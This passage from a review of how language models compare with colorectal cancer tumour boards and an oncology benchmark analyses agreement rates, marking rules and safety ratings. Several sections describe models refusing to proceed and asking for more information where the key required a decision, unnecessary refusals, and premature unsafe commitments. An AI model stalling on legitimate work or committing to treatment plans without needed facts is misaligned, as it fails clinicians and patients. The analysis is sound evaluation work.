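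Gemini's prompt also contained the National Cancer Institute's treatment guidance, which was about 85,000 tokens long, compared with about 3,200 for the patient's case. The team's hardware could not run MedGemma on such a long prompt, so MedGemma did not receive the guidance. Any difference in their results could therefore be due to the guidance as well as the quality of the models.

The researchers sorted the recommendations into six categories: surgery or another procedure, chemotherapy before or after surgery, palliative chemotherapy, chemoradiotherapy, surveillance, and further tests. Gemini chose the same category as the board in 85.0% of cases. MedGemma did so in 70.3% at a temperature of 0 and 73.5% at a temperature of 1. The weighted kappas were 0.79 for Gemini, and 0.57 and 0.61 for MedGemma at the same two temperatures. The weighting is hard to interpret because the six categories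 have no natural order.

Two senior board members then compared the details, including drugs and radiotherapy, without knowing which model had written each recommendation. They found that 81.7% of Gemini's recommendations fully agreed with the board's, compared with 57.0% and 62.3% of MedGemma's.

Gemini disagreed with the board most often about surgery and chemoradiotherapy. At a temperature of 0, MedGemma matched 92.9% of the board's decisions to give chemotherapy before or after surgery, but only 39.3% of its decisions to keep a patient under surveillance. MedGemma probably recommended chemotherapy for many patients whom the board chose only to monitor. It matched 11.1% of the board's decisions on surgery, but that could be one case out of nine, so the figure may be unreliable.

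Part of the disagreement may also be due to timing. Gemini answered in December 2025 and January 2026, while some of the board's decisions dated from early 2022. A model that followed newer guidance could be scored lower for recommending a treatment that the board had no reason to consider at the time.

### Were the alternatives safe?

The same two board members rated each recommendation as safe, potentially risky (it could lead to suboptimal or delayed treatment) or harmful. They considered 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations safe, compared with 62.3% of MedGemma's at a temperature of 0 and 62.7% at a temperature of 1. Some of the remaining 16.3% of Gemini's recommendations were potentially risky rather than harmful.

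The percentages for safe advice are very close to those for full agreement. Gemini's advice fully matched the board's in 245 cases and was safe in 251. If every recommendation that fully matched the board's was also safe, the raters judged only 6 of Gemini's other 55 recommendations to be safe. On the same assumption, they judged 16 of the 129 MedGemma recommendations that did not fully match the board's to be safe at a temperature of 0, and 1 of 113 at a temperature of 1.

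The study defined a partly concordant recommendation as clinically acceptable, so one would expect more of the departures to be rated safe. The departures may have been poor, but the raters also belonged to the board that had made the original decisions and may have seen a different plan as a risk. Farzaliyeva and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. They also did not systematically record how often the two raters disagreed before agreeing on a joint rating. The safety ratings are therefore weak evidence of anything beyond agreement with that board.

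### Three reasoning models on 1,423 cases

The largest study found much lower agreement. In 2026, Qu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-Plus on 1,423 Chinese cases. According to Tian and colleagues, the models received structured data and free-text summaries from the clinical records, and had to answer with a code for one of four treatment types. The prompt asked them to play several roles, presumably those of the specialists on a tumour board.

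The three models agreed with the board in 62.5% to 65.4% of cases, which Nikitaras and colleagues describe as only "fair" agreement by kappa. That label conventionally means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the agreement could be due to chance. For the highest agreement, 65.4%,

(0.654 − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) ≤ 0.40, so pₑ ≥ 0.42.

With four equally common treatments, chance agreement would be 25%. Here it was at least 42%, and chance agreement can't exceed the share of the board's most common choice, so the board must have chosen one treatment in at least 42% of cases. A program that always recommended that treatment would have matched the board in all of those cases.

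Qu and colleagues also ran the models repeatedly. Tian and colleagues report that o3-mini gave the most stable answers and agreed best with the experts. Answers changed more often when the cancer had spread or the staging was incomplete. The primary analysis excluded cases with unstable answers, which probably made the models look better than they would in practice, where a doctor may ask only once and won't know that asking again would have produced different advice.

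Poor records may explain some of the low agreement, since about half the cases lacked the tumour's T or N stage. Tundra Space's *Comparison of Large Language Models and Expert Multidisciplinary Team Decisions*, a registry entry that appears to describe the same study, lists the board's notes among the data for the models. Those notes could have raised agreement by hinting at the decision, although the modest scores suggest that they did not make it obvious.

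### Before and after surgery

Chatziisaak and colleagues compared GPT-4's recommendations with the tumour board's at two points in the care of 100 consecutive patients from late 2023. Three of the researchers judged whether each pair of recommendations agreed fully, agreed in part or differed substantially, for example because one was meant to cure the patient and the other to relieve symptoms. GPT-4 is now out of date, but the comparison shows which decisions were harder.

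| Meeting | Cases | Full agreement | Partial agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 98 | 71 (72.5%) | 10 (10.2%) | 17 (17.3%) |
| After treatment | 93 | 77 (82.8%) | 11 (11.8%) | 5 (5.4%) |

Before treatment, the board has to decide whether a patient can tolerate surgery. After an operation, the board has the pathologist's report and mainly chooses between chemotherapy and surveillance. GPT-4 tended to recommend palliative care for older and sicker patients for whom the board recommended treatment aimed at a cure. The patients on whom GPT-4 and the board disagreed before treatment averaged 77.6 years old, compared with 67.8 for those on whom they fully agreed. The group with disagreements included all four patients in ASA class IV.

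When the team excluded patients over 77 and those in ASA class III or IV, full agreement was 85.1% before treatment and 80.4% afterwards. Agreement was no longer higher at the later meeting, which suggests that frail patients accounted for most of that advantage. A written summary contains little information about how frail a patient is. ASA class III includes both people who walk several miles a day and people who can hardly leave a chair, and board members may have met the patient, whereas the model has only the summary.

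In the Ankara study, 72.3% of the patients needed a decision on treatment after surgery. Gemini's agreement with the tumour board was broadly similar for patients before surgery and for those with metastatic disease, but much lower when the cancer had come back. Treating a recurrence involves questions that don't arise with a first tumour, such as how much more radiation the pelvis can tolerate.

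### Colon and rectum

In the Swiss study, GPT-4 fully agreed with the board before treatment on 24 of 38 rectal cancers (63%) and 43 of 53 colon cancers (81%). Rectal cancer should be harder for a model, because the board must choose among several treatments before surgery. But GPT-4 disagreed substantially on about the same share of each, 16% of rectal cancers and 17% of colon cancers. The remaining cases (8 rectal and 1 colon) were partial agreements, in which GPT-4 usually got the general direction right but differed on something relevant to the treatment.

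Chatziisaak and colleagues estimated that the odds of partial rather than full agreement were 16 times as high for rectal cancer. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 190, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. They misinterpret this odds ratio in their text as a 16% greater chance.

In Ankara, Gemini's agreement with the tumour board did not differ significantly between colon and rectal cancer, although only 64 of the 300 patients had rectal cancer. Gemini's weakness on chemoradiotherapy, which doctors use mainly for rectal tumours, is consistent with the Swiss result.

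In *Comparing the Management Recommendations of Large Language Model*, a pilot study focused on the rectum, Horesh, Emile and colleagues (2024) included only 15 patients, 80% of whom had rectal cancer as their main diagnosis. They gave GPT-3.5 a summary of each case and a zero-shot prompt asking for the next best step in treatment. *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors* notes that they sometimes had to prompt it repeatedly to get a sufficiently specialised plan. Three colorectal surgeons rated the agreement between GPT-3.5's recommendations and the tumour board's at an average of 4.08 out of 5.

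The surgeons didn't agree well with each other. Their kappas ranged from 0.33 to 0.58 for how closely the chatbot matched the board, and were below 0.10, little better than chance, for whether its recommendations were justified. With agreement this low, their average rating of 4.08 doesn't establish how well GPT-3.5 handled rectal cancer.

### Early and metastatic disease

Agreement is usually lower for metastatic disease. Qu and colleagues found this even after adjusting for other factors, while a deep tumour or affected lymph nodes made no clear difference. Gemini also disagreed with the board more often in stage IV than in stages I to III. Nikitaras and colleagues report that a 2023 study of 157 patients by Vela Ulloa and colleagues found lower kappas in stage IV too.

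In a test by Choo and colleagues, GPT-4 matched the tumour board's decisions in 86.7% of cases. All 30 patients had stage IV, recurrent or multiple colorectal cancers. But the comparison covered only the broad strategy, such as whether to operate and whether to give treatment before or after surgery, and not the choice of drugs or radiotherapy.

MedGemma agreed with the board more often in stage III than in stage II. Most patients have chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colon cancer, so a model that always recommends it will usually be right. In stage II, whether to give chemotherapy depends on risk factors and the patient's health.

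Birsin and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5's recommendations with a tumour board's for 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* reports that the model and the board agreed on whether to give chemotherapy in 91.1% of cases (kappa 0.72). Agreement fell to 70.4% (kappa 0.54) when the options were observation, a single 5-FU-type drug or a combination with oxaliplatin. So for about 37 patients, both recommended chemotherapy but differed on whether it should include oxaliplatin.

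When ChatGPT-5 disagreed with the tumour board, it usually recommended the more intensive treatment. Its agreement with the board was again lower for older patients and those in poorer health. GPT-4 had erred towards less intensive treatment for frail patients in Switzerland. These results are compatible because a model can recommend surgery too rarely for 80-year-olds but still add drugs after surgery too often.

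### How exact the match has to be

In *Not Whether to Operate but How Far*, Yanagita, Saito and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models a narrower question about 109 patients at two hospitals, namely whether the surgeons should perform the standard operation as recommended or modify it in one of four ways. They compared the models' answers with the decisions the surgeons' conference had made before the operations.

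The surgeons kept the standard operation for 65 patients, so always answering "appropriate" would have been right in 59.6% of cases. With a basic prompt, the models scored between 64.2% and 76.1%, and the best kappa was 0.50. For the 44 patients whose operation the surgeons modified, the models named the correct type of modification in only 13.6% to 31.8% of cases. Advice would have been most useful for these patients, yet the models could do poorly on them and still reach an overall accuracy of about 70%.

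A prompt that set out the surgeons' reasoning in three steps helped the three weakest models and made the two strongest worse. Extended reasoning did not help the two models in which the team could switch it on and off. GPT-OSS changed its answer for 20 of the 109 patients when the team repeated a run with the same settings.

The table lists the studies that compared a model directly with a board or conference and measured agreement as a percentage.

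| Study | Cases | Model | What had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farzaliyeva and colleagues | 300 | Gemini 2.5 with a guideline | One of six treatment categories | 85.0% |
| Farzaliyeva and colleagues | The same 300 | MedGemma 27B | One of six treatment categories | 70.3% and 73.5% |
| Qu and colleagues | 1,423 | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-Plus | One of four treatment categories | 62.5–65.4% |
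| Birsin and colleagues | 179, stage II colon | ChatGPT-5 | Chemotherapy or observation | 91.1% |
| Birsin and colleagues | The same 179 | ChatGPT-5 | Observation, one drug or a combination | 70.4% |
| Yanagita and colleagues | 109 | Seven open models | Standard operation or type of modification | 64.2–76.1% |
| Chatziisaak and colleagues | 98 before treatment, 93 after | GPT-4 | Overall treatment plan | 72.5% and 82.8% |
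| Choo and colleagues | 30, advanced or complex | GPT-4 | Broad strategy | 86.7% |

Loose matching also affected the results for Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that predates today's chatbots. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reported 66.9% agreement in 175 patients, and another Chinese team reported 91% in about 250. Farzaliyeva and colleagues point out that studies of Watson counted a match if the board's choice was among the options Watson either recommended or listed "for consideration". Under this rule, listing more options makes a match more likely.

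### Ratings of six liver-metastasis cases

*Comparison of DeepSeek-V3.1 and ChatGPT-5 in Multidisciplinary Team Decision-making* judged the models by specialists' ratings instead of past decisions. The Chinese study covered six invented patients with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, who differed in extent of disease, mutations and general health. Four specialists scored each model's plans from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including accuracy, completeness, use of recent research and ethical safety.

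DeepSeek averaged 4.27 and ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.08, but ChatGPT-5 scored higher for a man with a blocked bowel and more than ten liver tumours (4.43 versus 3.36). Of all the specialties, radiotherapy had the largest gap between the models, with DeepSeek averaging 4.55 and ChatGPT-5 3.38. The reported p value below 0.01 for this gap is unconvincing because each specialty had only one rater, so the 42 scores behind each average came from one radiation oncologist rating plans for the same six cases.

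For one patient, whose tumour had both a BRAF and a KRAS mutation, DeepSeek cited a 2025 trial and recommended a BRAF inhibitor, an EGFR antibody and FOLFOX, while ChatGPT-5 recommended intensive chemotherapy with bevacizumab. The paper credits DeepSeek with using newer evidence, but a KRAS mutation is normally a reason to avoid EGFR antibodies, so another panel of raters might have preferred ChatGPT-5's plan. For another patient, who had an MSI-high tumour, ChatGPT-5 recommended immunotherapy after surgery. The paper calls this potentially harmful overtreatment because no guideline or large randomised trial supported it.

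### Molecular tumour boards

A molecular tumour board looks for drugs that match a tumour's mutations, often after standard treatments have stopped working. In 2025, Schmutz and colleagues gave GPT-4 clinical summaries and pathology reports from 20 such cases in Germany. Nikitaras and colleagues report that GPT-4 suggested more treatments than the board, in less time, but relied more often on weak evidence such as laboratory studies. Its suggestions were only moderately consistent across repeated prompts. Agreement is a poor measure here because a longer list of drugs is more likely to include the board's choice. Molecular boards also see many types of cancer, so the results apply only indirectly to colorectal cancer.

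### When the board and the guideline differ

GPT-4 and the Swiss board disagreed in 17 cases before treatment. The board had followed the German guideline in 16 of them, so by that standard most of these disagreements were GPT-4's errors. The two partly agreed in another 10 cases, and in 7 of those both recommendations were compatible with the guideline, so the difference was usually a choice between acceptable plans.

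A newer model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, performed better. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) tested it on the cases of 30 postoperative patients at a German hospital, ten each with pancreatic, stomach and colorectal cancer. They gave the model the guidelines, ran each case three times and took the majority answer. A surgical oncologist had worked out what the guideline in force at the time recommended.

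The model and the board each fully followed the German guideline in 21 of the 30 cases. Both followed it in 17, so each followed it alone in four cases, and neither did in five. Scoring the model by its agreement with the board could have counted against it in the four cases where only the model followed the guideline. The board may have had good reasons for departing from the guideline in those cases, such as an illness that the summary didn't mention.

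GPT-5.4 fully followed the guideline in 5 of 10 colorectal cancer cases, compared with 8 of 10 for each of the other two cancers. Krollmann and colleagues attribute this to the many optional choices in the colorectal guideline, especially in stage II. Most of the minor deviations in single runs concerned colorectal patients. With ten patients per cancer, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

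### What agreement with a board can't measure

A model's agreement with a tumour board needs to be compared with a clinician's. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* makes this comparison for 101 patients with brain tumours. An independent specialist agreed with the board about radiotherapy in 89.9% of cases, while GPT-4 agreed in 76%. If specialists agreed with colorectal boards equally often, Gemini's 85.0% would be close to a specialist's rate. But the brain tumour study asked only about radiotherapy, and Farzaliyeva and colleagues had no independent clinicians judge their 300 cases.

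All these colorectal studies used the decisions of one or two hospitals. Boards elsewhere may decide differently about the same tumour for reasons such as who attends, what equipment the hospital has and which treatments it can offer.

Agreement also can't show whether patients would have done better on the model's advice, because they received the board's treatment. Mao and colleagues compared survival between patients for whom Watson's advice matched the board's decision and those for whom it didn't. Any difference could be because matches were more common for patients with a better outlook.

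Nikitaras and colleagues describe a study by Perez and colleagues in which boards for various cancers used a model during their meetings. The boards refined 10.3% of their final recommendations and replaced 3.4% in response to its input. Researchers would still need to run a trial in which some boards use a model, and follow the patients, to learn whether such changes improve care.

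## A benchmark of 2,005 treatment decisions

A tumour board's decisions reflect the habits of one hospital. The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2026, takes its answers from wider sources. It has 1,586 questions generated from NCCN guidelines for all kinds of cancer and 419 based on published reports of colorectal cancer patients. In May 2026 the team tested nine general models from 2025 and 2026. For 42.1% of the questions, none of the models gave a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues call this a "collective capability boundary" and doubt that more training data would remove it. Some of these failures are probably real, but others depend on what the answer key counts as correct.

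### Where the questions come from

NCCN lays out its guidelines as decision trees, which start from facts about the patient, split at each criterion and end in a recommendation. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turned 55 of these trees into multiple-choice questions. All the options for a question came from the same tree, so the models never had to work out which tree applied. Zhang and colleagues set out to test whether models could also choose the right tree.

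The benchmark's software processed 69 NCCN guidelines, as they stood in March 2026, in eight stages. Five stages used a language model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, for judgements such as what each page contained and which evidence belonged to which decision. The other three followed fixed rules. Anyone can rerun the software when NCCN updates a guideline.

For the colorectal cases, the team searched the medical database PubMed for reports of advanced, metastatic or recurrent disease, mostly from 2020 onwards. They found about 500 articles and kept 419 cases. The correct answer to each is the drug treatment the patient received.

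The table shows the main types of guideline question.

| Question type | Number | What the model has to do | Colorectal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel options | 920 | Choose among treatments that the guideline permits | FOLFOX or CAPOX for stage III colon cancer |
| Missing information | 348 | Ask for a fact that the decision depends on | Metastatic disease with unknown RAS and BRAF status |
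| In-guide handoff | 136 | Move the patient to another section of the same guideline | CEA rises during follow-up, so the patient moves from surveillance to tests for recurrence |
| Upstream routing | 110 | Pick the right pathway before planning treatment | An MSI-high metastatic tumour belongs on the pathway for mismatch-repair deficiency |
| Evidence resolution | 69 | Name the evidence that would decide between pathways | An unclear spot on the liver needs a scan or biopsy before anyone can say whether the cancer has spread |

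Three more questions have only one permitted path. The first two examples come from Zhang and colleagues, who illustrate the other types with other cancers. The last three examples therefore follow the layout of NCCN's colon guideline. The Polish edition (NCCN, 2024) has separate pages for operable cancer, suspected metastases, surveillance and recurrence, and another NCCN edition has separate pages for mismatch-repair deficiency.

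### How the program marks a reply

Each model must answer in a set format that includes a decision (for example, to stop because information is missing or to proceed with treatment), the next step, any facts it needs, and its reasoning. A program marks every reply using fixed rules and no language model, so the same reply always gets the same mark.

The program first checks whether the model's decision to stop or proceed matches the key. If the correct decision is to stop, the program compares the facts requested in the model's answer with those in the key, giving less weight to common words such as "status". If the correct decision is to proceed, it compares the wording of the model's next step with the key's and requires an overlap of at least 0.35. It then grades the answer as correct, partial or incorrect.

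The program also labels failures. Twelve of the labels describe clinical mistakes, such as taking the wrong route, ignoring a biomarker or recommending a drug that the answer key rules out. Two are for replies that the program couldn't read.

For a colorectal case, the program compares the drugs the model recommended with the drugs the patient received. Precision is the share of the model's drugs that the patient received, and recall is the share of the patient's drugs that the model named. F1 combines the two, as it did for the staging systems. A reply is correct if F1 is at least 0.67, the aim of treatment matches, and the model recommends nothing that the key rules out. A reply with an F1 above zero but below 0.67 gets a partial mark.

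The program appears to treat FOLFOX as one drug, since it converts variants such as FOLFOX4 to the single name "folfox". Suppose that the patient received FOLFOX and bevacizumab, and the model recommends only FOLFOX. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.667.

That is just below 0.67, so the reply counts as only partly correct under the published rule. If the code rounds scores to two decimal places before comparing them, the reply counts as correct. The published rule doesn't mention rounding, which could affect every case where one list has two entries and the other has only one of them.

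The next table applies the stated rule to other replies in the same case, assuming that the program also treats CAPOX as one drug and that the aim of treatment matches.

| Model's reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLFOX and bevacizumab | 1 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| FOLFOX, bevacizumab and an extra drug that the key doesn't rule out | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | Correct |
| FOLFOX | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | Partial |
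| CAPOX and bevacizumab | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Partial |
| CAPOX | 0 | 0 | 0 | Incorrect |

The rule allows one unnecessary drug here but not one missing drug. It also penalises CAPOX, although the benchmark's own example allows either FOLFOX or CAPOX in stage III. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a looser score that accepts a drug from the same class, such as capecitabine for 5-FU, but the verdicts use the strict score.

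### Results

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on the guideline questions, 37.2%. GLM-5.1, an open model from China, had the best colorectal score, 33.8%.

| Model | Guideline questions correct | Colorectal score | In-guide handoffs correct | Upstream routing correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 28.0% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.5% | 33.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-5 | 32.2% | 20.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
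| Qwen 3.6-Plus | 31.8% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 31.5% | 23.4% | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.2% | 25.0% | 14.0% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 20.6% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 15.8% | 19.7% | 7.4% | 10.0% |

Claude's lead on the guideline questions was statistically significant. The next five models, from GLM-5.1 to GPT-5.5, did not differ significantly from one another.

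The colorectal scores are probably averages that include partial matches, rather than shares of cases solved. All the models failed on 278 of the 419 cases, leaving 141 that at least one model solved. If GLM-5.1's score of 33.8% were a share of cases solved, that model alone would have solved about 142. The paper also describes the same figure elsewhere as a drug-matching F1.

Claude's results support this reading. It answered 34.2% of all 2,005 questions correctly, or about 686, and 590 of these were guideline questions. The remaining correct answers, about 96, were on colorectal cases, which gives a colorectal score of 23%, compared with the published 28.0%.

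The models failed on different questions, so combining them helps somewhat. At least one of Claude, Minimax M2.7 and GPT-5.5 was right on 50.7% of the questions, and at least one of all nine models was right on 57.9%. To reach these figures, a hospital would have to run several models and also know which one was right each time.

### Most guideline questions reward a request for information

Zhang and colleagues say that about 84% of the guideline questions (1,337 of 1,586) require the model to ask for more information before acting. That total includes all 920 parallel-option questions, although the researchers also say that in these questions the model "must select the option appropriate for the patient's specific situation".

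The results suggest that the answer in the key is usually to request more information. Claude was one of seven cautious models that chose to proceed, or to send the patient to another pathway, in at most 9.0% of questions, which is no more than about 180 even if all 2,005 are counted. Claude answered 457 parallel-option questions correctly, so at least 277 of those answers must have been requests for information.

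For a patient with stage III colon cancer who could have either FOLFOX or CAPOX, an oncologist might be satisfied with a reply that recommends CAPOX and explains when FOLFOX would be better. But if the correct answer in the key is to stop and ask for more information, the program marks that reply as a failure to ask. A request for information earns full credit only if it names the facts in the key, though several different facts could reasonably influence the choice.

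The same ambiguity affects what Zhang and colleagues call the knowledge-to-action gap. In 3.1% to 9.1% of questions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. They report that this often happened when the model had to choose between permitted regimens and asked for more information instead, although by their own count those questions require asking for more information.

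### Choosing the right pathway

The models did worst on questions that required moving a patient to another part of the guideline (in-guide handoffs) or choosing a pathway at the start (upstream routing). All the models failed the same 77.2% of handoff questions and 64.5% of routing questions, compared with 21.7% of parallel-option questions. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 14.0% of the handoff questions and 19.1% of the routing questions correctly.

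All nine models were graded "incorrect" on the same nine questions, with no partial credit. These questions all involved a handoff or a choice of pathway, and two were about rectal cancer. The paper classes the rectal questions as "cross-guideline transition", meaning the patient has to move between guidelines, but gives no further details. NCCN publishes separate guidelines for colon and rectal cancer (Guideline Central, 2026). A model that confused the two could leave out treatment before surgery.

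Caution explains part of this weakness. The answer key appears to require the model to proceed on these questions, but seven of the nine models almost always stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview proceeded more readily than Gemini 2.5 Pro and beat it on both types of question, despite scoring lower overall. But GPT-5.5 proceeded at least 246 times, enough to cover all of these questions, and still got only about 40 of them right.

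The marking may also account for some of the failures. If the answer key is "recurrence and workup" and the model answers "repeat the CEA test and arrange a CT scan", the two share almost no words. A doctor might accept the model's answer, but the marking program might not find enough overlap. Six of the nine questions that every model got wrong are labelled "ambiguous routing target", which could refer to a fault in the question or a mistake by the models.

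Other studies also suggest that applying a guideline is harder than recalling it. Meyer, Bresler and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the NCCN rectal cancer guidelines. Eight replies (5.9%) contained incorrect information, and these were concentrated in treatment decisions with several conditional steps.

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had small models extract the facts from a record and write the plan, while ordinary code chose the pathway. On a benchmark covering many diseases, Qwen3-8B's final decisions agreed with the guideline in 96.3% of cases with this system and 83.2% without it. Methods in which several models discussed a case, or one model repeatedly reviewed its work, performed much worse than the coded rules. The system's gain was less than one percentage point on *MedGUIDE*, where the rules often leave several options open. These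 results show that a program can remove many pathway errors without a better model, though Zhang and colleagues' larger models might gain less from such rules.

Supplying the guideline may also help. The benchmark that Lu and colleagues used, MEGA-CDP, includes the relevant guideline with each case. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right final decision in 75.4% of the benchmark's cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 65.1%. The same models scored 37.2% and 15.8% on Zhang and colleagues' guideline questions, but the cases and marking differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the guideline text. A model could also reach the right decision through the wrong steps, since even Claude skipped or reordered some.

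### Committing too early

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. Zhang and colleagues measure this by combining two labels, one for acting when the answer key requires the model to stop and one for selecting a treatment before confirming that the patient is eligible. GPT-5.5 made such unsafe commitments in 20.6% of guideline questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models.

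GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made more of these errors mainly because they committed more often. They proceeded or changed pathway in 27.0% and 33.0% of questions, respectively, while the other models did so in 5.2% to 9.0%. If these rates cover the same questions, about 76% of GPT-5.5's commitments and 63% of Gemini's were unsafe according to the answer key, as were at least 47% of each cautious model's (4.2 divided by 9.0). The cautious models' commitments were therefore not clearly more reliable.

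"Unsafe" here means that an answer contradicts the answer key. Nobody assessed whether each patient would have come to harm. The program could give the same label to recommending cetuximab before a RAS test, which could be dangerous, and to choosing CAPOX where FOLFOX is equally acceptable, which usually wouldn't be.

Between the two Gemini versions, decisions to stop for more evidence fell from 155 to 4, and unsafe commitments rose from 104 to 331. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to tuning for "agentic" work, in which a model completes tasks on its own. This is plausible, but the versions probably differ in many other ways, and the study did not isolate the effect of this tuning.

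Models that look cautious on this benchmark may not be cautious elsewhere. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from medical exam questions and let five models decline to answer. The models still picked a wrong option in 55% to 81% of the US-style questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so most often. They also answered 73% to 96% of health questions that lacked important context but contained no sign of danger. The reply format in Zhang and colleagues' test included stopping as one of the decisions, which may have encouraged models to choose it.

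Telling a model to be careful has a limited effect. In Handler and colleagues' study, a safety prompt reduced the average rate of wrong picks on the exam questions from about 70% to 48%. Most models lost little accuracy on questions that did have a correct option, but Grok 3 lost more.

More caution isn't always better. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests models on cases where a missing fact could change the answer and on cases where it couldn't. Models that avoided premature judgements when the fact mattered tended to refuse unnecessarily when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark provides little evidence about unnecessary refusals, because only about 16% of its guideline questions require the model to proceed.

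Models also differ on when the evidence is sufficient. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave Qwen, Gemini and GPT models the same 200 incomplete cases. The models differed in 137 of the cases on whether to decide, ask or defer to a doctor.

In 6.0% of the colorectal cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended at least one drug that the answer key explicitly ruled out. This was the highest rate of any model, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the top score on the guideline questions. Such a recommendation could matter more to a patient than an unnecessary question, but the main scores weight both mistakes equally.

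### What the colorectal cases measure

Doctors rarely publish a report about a patient who had FOLFOX and responded as expected. They are more likely to write about a rare mutation, an unusual combination of drugs or an unexpected recovery. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that published cases favour unusual treatment. They say that an incorrect mark means the model did not reproduce the doctor's decision, and doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks knowledge of the guideline.

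A model that recommended the standard treatment for every patient could therefore score badly. It could also lose marks for choosing a newer drug than the patient's doctor chose. So the 278 unsolved cases are weak evidence that models give poor advice on colorectal cancer.

The paper nevertheless includes these cases in its headline figure of 42.1% for questions that no model solved. Without them, the share is 35.7%. The paper also treats a good colorectal score as a sign that a model can depart from a guideline as an experienced doctor would. A case report can't show that the departure was right, because nobody knows how the patient would have done on standard treatment. A model's answer could also match the published report because the model memorized it.

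### How far the clinicians' checks go

Zhang and colleagues support the benchmark with two checks by oncologists. In the first, two oncologists reviewed the program's marks on 225 replies, 25 of which both saw. They agreed with the program in 228 of 245 usable judgements (93.1%), with weighted kappas of 0.94 and 0.79, and with each other on 22 of the 25 shared replies. This is good evidence that the program applies the answer key much as a doctor would.

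The oncologists' review is weaker evidence that the models' advice was bad. The oncologists could see both the answer key and the program's verdict, which may have influenced them, and they were told not to judge the key itself. The paper also credits two of its co-authors with clinical adjudication, so the reviewers may not have been independent of the team.

Small disagreements about partial marks could matter more than the 93.1% suggests. Zhang and colleagues stress that the oncologists endorsed all nine "incorrect" verdicts they reviewed. But of the 845 questions that no model solved, 481 received a partial mark for all nine models. One oncologist accepted 91.0% of the partial marks. If each of nine such marks had a 9% chance of deserving full credit, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be

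1 − 0.91⁹ = 0.57.

With the other oncologist's rate of 97.3%, the figure is 22%. Both figures are probably too high, because most replies to the unsolved questions had very little in common with the key, and their average content score was 0.09 out of 1. Still, a question no longer belongs in the unsolved group if even one of its nine replies deserves full credit, so the 42.1% is more sensitive to strict marking than any single model's score. Zhang and colleagues accept that strict marking may explain some of the 42.1%, though they consider the effect small.

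For the second check, two other oncologists examined the answer key for 80 of the 845 unsolved questions without seeing any model's reply. Both could trace 76 of the answers (95.0%) to the guideline, and both judged only two to be wrong. Neither judged any of the nine answers that every model missed to be wrong, including the two on rectal cancer. However, they could also call an answer "arguable", which did not count as wrong. An answer can also appear in a guideline without being the only acceptable one.

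This check covered only three colorectal cases. Colorectal cases make up a third of the unsolved questions, so a proportional sample of 80 would have included about 26. The paper reports that the colorectal answers did markedly worse than the guideline answers on both correctness and traceability. The 95% figure therefore supports the answer key for the guideline questions, but provides almost no support for the colorectal key.

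## Specialised models and treatment planning with hidden information

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark tested general models, but two US teams have trained small models specifically for colorectal treatment planning. Both teams started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024 with eight billion parameters, the numbers that training changes. A model of this size can run on a hospital's own computers.

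Both teams also used reinforcement learning. Each model produces several answers to the same case, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The University of Florida's model, GatorOnco, receives a description of the patient and can search a guideline. The model at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) starts with one line about the patient and has to request the rest.

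### How GatorOnco learned to plan treatment

Lyu and colleagues first trained Llama on 282 billion tokens of text, including 166 billion from clinical notes at the university's hospitals, UF Health. Because training on so much specialised text can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, they merged the result with a version of Llama that Meta had tuned to follow them. They then trained the merged model on about 6,800 questions and answers based on the NCCN guidelines, about 23,500 examples of medical reasoning, and real patients' cases.

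The cases came from 395 colorectal cancer patients at UF Health. Oncologists found the note from each patient's first oncology visit and marked the treatment given, the types of treatment worth considering, and the written plan. The team used 316 cases for development and kept 79 for testing, 48 of them rectal cancers. It excluded these patients' notes from the 166 billion tokens of training text, so GatorOnco could not have memorised the test cases from that text.

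In the last stage of training, the reward for each answer was

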